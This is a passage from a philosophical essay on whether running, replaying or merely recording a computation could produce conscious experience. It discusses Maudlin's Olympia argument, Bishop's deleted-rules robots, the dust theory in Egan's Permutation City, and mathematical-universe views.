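4. Put a float in each trough and fix it with a latch at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still.
5. Connect each float by a chain to a separate copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds motionless in the state she would have reached by then. If the float moves, it pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops.

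At the end of step 3, the machine is much like a replay. The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but it would make them whatever the troughs contained. The machine is not processing any information, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache.

The floats and the copies of Klara let the complete machine, Olympia, respond correctly to any arrangement of full and empty troughs, so it runs the same program as Klara. If the third trough should be empty when the arm arrives but someone has filled it, the float rises and frees the third copy of Klara, which does whatever the program requires when the trough is full. A run of 1,000 steps needs 1,001 copies, one for each step and one to carry on afterwards.

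When the troughs contain what they should, however, the floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and none of the copies moves. The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, while the necessity claim implies that the arm would not have one without the copies. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the supervenience claim the experience must be the same.

Removing a thousand clockwork machines might seem a large physical change, so Maudlin offers two smaller ones. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, without touching them. A copy that came free would now jam at once, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and her toothache should disappear. In the second, the chains slowly rust, and her toothache should stop on the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nothing ever pulls on them.

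A computationalist might answer that a change in what would have happened under other conditions is itself a change in physical activity. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, although a ball launched differently would now take a different path.

He also applies the argument to brains. Suppose two perfect recordings of a person's brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but someone cut an unused connection in the brain after the first recording and before the second. He thinks a computationalist would have to admit that the person might have been conscious only the first time. This case is less worrying than Olympia's, since a sensible theory of consciousness would allow for a lost connection or two. It is harder to say what would happen if someone cut every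 connection the brain didn't use during the few minutes recorded.

Maudlin gives up the claim that running a program is sufficient for consciousness. He leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, and that running a program may be one of the requirements. He also requires that the parts that make it true that a system is running a program be the same parts that produce its behaviour, and Olympia fails this requirement.

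### Rules that never come into play

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion by removing parts instead of adding them. He begins with an example of Turing's, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. The wheel's rules cover what happens with the brake on and with it off. If the brake stays off, the rules for the brake are never used, and the wheel does exactly what a simpler wheel with no brake would do.

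Bishop then imagines two robots that look at a red square. The first has a program with the same organisation as a conscious brain. The second only passes through the first robot's sequence of states. Because the first robot sees only the red square, much of its program goes unused. He deletes the unused sequences of states one by one until the first robot has become a copy of the second. After each deletion, the first robot still reports that the square is red.

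Bishop models this on Chalmers's fading qualia argument. He finds it implausible that deleting rules the robot never uses could dim its experience, so he concludes that the two robots have the same experience if the first has any. But anything that passes through enough different states, such as Putnam's rock, can match the second robot's sequence. So if running a program produces experiences, experiences are everywhere, and Bishop takes this to refute functionalism.

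Bishop reports Chalmers's answer that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the second merely acts like a clockwork toy. In the original argument, a person with some silicon neurons keeps the same organisation and could respond normally to anything, whereas each of Bishop's deletions takes away an ability. A robot near the end of the series would say "red" if someone showed it a green square. A change in experience is less surprising when abilities change too. Chalmers therefore rejects the premise that unused parts of a program are irrelevant to experience.

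Bishop replies that a conscious robot can lose its sensitivity to input. Suppose damage to its visual system freezes the stored image that its program reads, so the program always receives a red square. The robot will say "red" whatever is in front of it, but its program runs as usual, so its experience should be the same as before. This shows that experience doesn't require sensitivity to the outside world, as dreams already suggest. But the damaged robot's program would still respond if something changed the stored image, unlike the clockwork robot's. A dreamer's neurons also respond to one another. Bishop's reply doesn't show that experience can survive the loss of this internal sensitivity.

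### Can idle parts matter?

According to Campero and colleagues, Klein says the problem is that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. He supports the claim about consciousness with anaesthetics, which presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is weak evidence, because a drug that stops a neuron from firing also changes how the neuron would respond to other signals. We can't tell from anaesthetised patients which change matters.

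Some people, including supporters of integrated information theory, accept that experience depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. The abstract of a talk, *counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, answers Bishop by treating expectations as dispositions. When you see a mug from the front, you may expect to see its handle if you turn it round. On this view, your brain's readiness to enter the matching state is part of what computes your present experience. If this view and computationalism are both true, scientists will not find the basis of experience by looking only at what a brain is doing at the time.

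This makes it less strange that inactive parts could matter. A neuron that receives too little input to fire still takes part in the brain's activity, because its not firing affects what its neighbours do. Campero and colleagues make a similar point about artificial networks, where a value of zero carries information. But the metal between Klara's gears differs from such a neuron because nothing in the machine responds to whether the metal is there. Anyone who thinks the metal matters still has to explain how it could make a toothache stop.

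Another reply is that the distinction between what happens and what would have happened is false. If A's firing causes C to fire, then normally C would have been silent without A, so facts about other possibilities are already part of what happens. This reply works well against the replayed brain, where the actual causes are different because C fires because of its log and not because of A. It doesn't help with Olympia, because adding the pieces of metal doesn't change any of the actual causes.

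Klein's own solution changes the account of implementation by tying a computation to the dispositions of the parts that carry it out, so extra structure makes no difference if it stays idle. This rules out Maudlin's step from the arm alone to Olympia, in which connecting the motionless copies turns a machine that computes nothing into one that runs the program. The arm would move the same way whatever was in the troughs, so on an account like Klein's, Olympia presumably isn't running the program while only the arm is moving, and therefore has no toothache whether or not the metal is there.

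Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks that a computational theory can survive Maudlin's argument. She argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. A theory could make consciousness depend on the computations a machine carries out rather than on whether it has the right algorithm available.

Tying the computation to the active parts seems the best of these answers, because it explains why both the replay and Olympia lack an experience without giving inactive objects any power. But it makes computational functionalism more demanding. A machine must give the right response to every input and have states that we can match with the program's, and its active parts must also affect one another in the right way. This last condition is close to Maudlin's extra requirement. Defenders of simulated minds then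 have to show that a laptop, or a clerk with a pencil, meets it.

### A record that nobody plays

If the replayed brain is conscious even though its neurons don't affect one another, it is hard to say why anyone needs to play the log at all.

The LessWrong post *The conscious tape* raises a problem for people who think that consciousness is the output of a computation. On that view, it doesn't matter which algorithm or machine produces the output. A Turing machine could write the whole output on a tape and stop. The tape would contain the same information as the output produced step by step, so if information is what matters, the motionless tape should be conscious. The post presents the alternative, that consciousness is the computing itself, as no easier to accept. Two programs with the same output could then differ in whether they are conscious, and a purely computational analysis wouldn't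 explain why.

The people who replied disagreed about whether a recording could itself be conscious. One had no objection to a conscious tape, provided it recorded the entire history of the computation and not just the final answer. Another answered that a history of consciousness is not consciousness, just as a full log of a program's run is not the program. The second commenter agreed, though, that a machine replaying the tape would reproduce the original experience. The first argued that the log and the run have the same mathematical structure, so any thought that can be found in one can be found in the other.

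Two things can have the same structure without sharing every property. A printed score can have the same structure as a performance, but it makes no sound. A toothache takes time, and Maudlin stresses that we can date experiences fairly precisely, but nothing on the tape happens at any particular time. Someone who thinks the tape is conscious could reply that time exists within the record, as it does within a novel, but a novel can describe a ten-minute toothache without producing any pain.

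In the same discussion, one participant asks whether we would have a duty to switch on a dormant machine that contains a conscious program. The machine's state after $N$ steps follows from its initial state and $N$. If the initial state is recorded, would it be enough to start a counter and say that the machine is running? Another participant compares the machine to a patient in a coma. Nobody would start a stopwatch and declare the patient well. The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes that running the program differs from merely specifying its states, which is the point in dispute.

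### No physical process at all

If the rules are deterministic, a record of ten minutes of brain activity follows entirely from its first state and the rules. Someone could burn every page after the first without losing any information. They could also burn the first page, because the number written on it would still exist as a mathematical object. The $10^{100}$th digit of pi has a definite value, though nobody is ever likely to calculate it, and so does the state of a simulated Simone at any moment. If running the simulation adds nothing to the record, and the record adds nothing to the mathematics, then Simone needs no physical process.

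The best-known version of this idea is in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). A simulated copy of a man called Paul Durham counts to ten while a computer calculates the moments of his life in the wrong order, and he notices nothing unusual. He concludes that his experiences don't depend on the order or place in which the underlying events happen, and that they could be assembled from unconnected events scattered through the universe like dust. On this view, nobody would have to arrange the events, because every possible pattern already exists among them.

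Durham's failure to notice anything is weak evidence, because the program would make him say the same things whatever order his states were computed in. Also, the later states of a complicated program usually can't be found without computing the earlier ones first, so the shuffled run would replay results that a computer had already calculated in order.

The scattered dust has the same problem as Putnam's rock. A commenter on *The conscious tape* describes a table that pairs a rock's states with those of a recorded mind, but such a table would already contain all the information about the mind. Similarly, we can find Durham's life in the dust only if we already have a complete description of that life. The dust also doesn't meet Chalmers's conditions, because its events don't reliably cause one another.

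Some people accept the conclusion without relying on the dust argument. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* notes that Bruno Marchal independently found an argument like Maudlin's in 1988. Marchal keeps the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind and gives up the claim that experience depends on physical activity. He concludes that computations, as mathematical objects, are more fundamental than the physical world, which has to be explained in terms of them.

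Tegmark argues that if the world exists independently of human beings, a complete description of it must be purely mathematical, and that the world is a mathematical structure. He holds that every other mathematical structure exists in the same sense. In his view, a brain and a simulation are parts of mathematical structures, so the question of whether a mind needs something physical in addition to the mathematics doesn't arise. A computer that simulates another world only lets us see its inhabitants, who would exist without the simulation.

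On this view, every possible life exists anyway, so deleting a simulated person doesn't end their life, and refusing to run a cruel simulation doesn't spare anyone. The view also makes it hard to explain why experience is so orderly. In some mathematically possible continuations of your present experience, the room you are in turns into a flock of birds. Defenders need a reason to expect an ordinary continuation, and the existence of all continuations doesn't provide one. One person who accepts the mathematical universe suggests that running a simulation still matters because it increases the share of worlds that contain a given experience.

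Opponents of the view that computation is enough for a mind treat the conclusion as a refutation. It is one only if each step towards it is sound, and a computational functionalist can reject the first step, from a running program to a replay. Mathematics determines what a simulated Simone would say, but it doesn't follow that anyone is saying it, just as a legal sequence of chess moves that nobody has played isn't a game that somebody won.

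### Where each position stops

Each stage keeps something from the one before it and loses something else:

| Stage | What it has lost | Who stops here |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain** | Nothing | Seth, who thinks that only living systems are conscious, and dfranke |
| **Running simulation, electronic or on paper** | Living tissue, and neurons that act directly on one another | Chalmers and other computational functionalists |
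| **Replay** | The effects of the parts on one another, and their responses to other possible signals | Those who think that passing through the right states is enough |
| **Stored record** | Any change from one state to the next | The commenter who called the tape conscious |
| **Bare description** | Any physical trace of the states | Marchal, Tegmark and Egan's character Durham |

Maudlin's view falls between the first two rows. He allows a mind made of silicon or water pipes if its parts affect one another as neurons do, but he denies that running a program guarantees this. Supporters of integrated information theory similarly accept some electronic brains but reject simulations on ordinary computers.

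The least stable position is that a replayed brain is conscious but the stored record is not. People who hold it have already given up the requirement that each state cause the next, so playing the record only adds that the states occur at successive times. One commenter defends the position by pointing out that a moment of experience seems to last between about 25 and 250 milliseconds, and so may take thousands or millions of neural events. That is a good reason to deny that a single frozen state is conscious. But the stored record contains all of those events in the right order, so to exclude it, the commenter must also require that the events actually happen.
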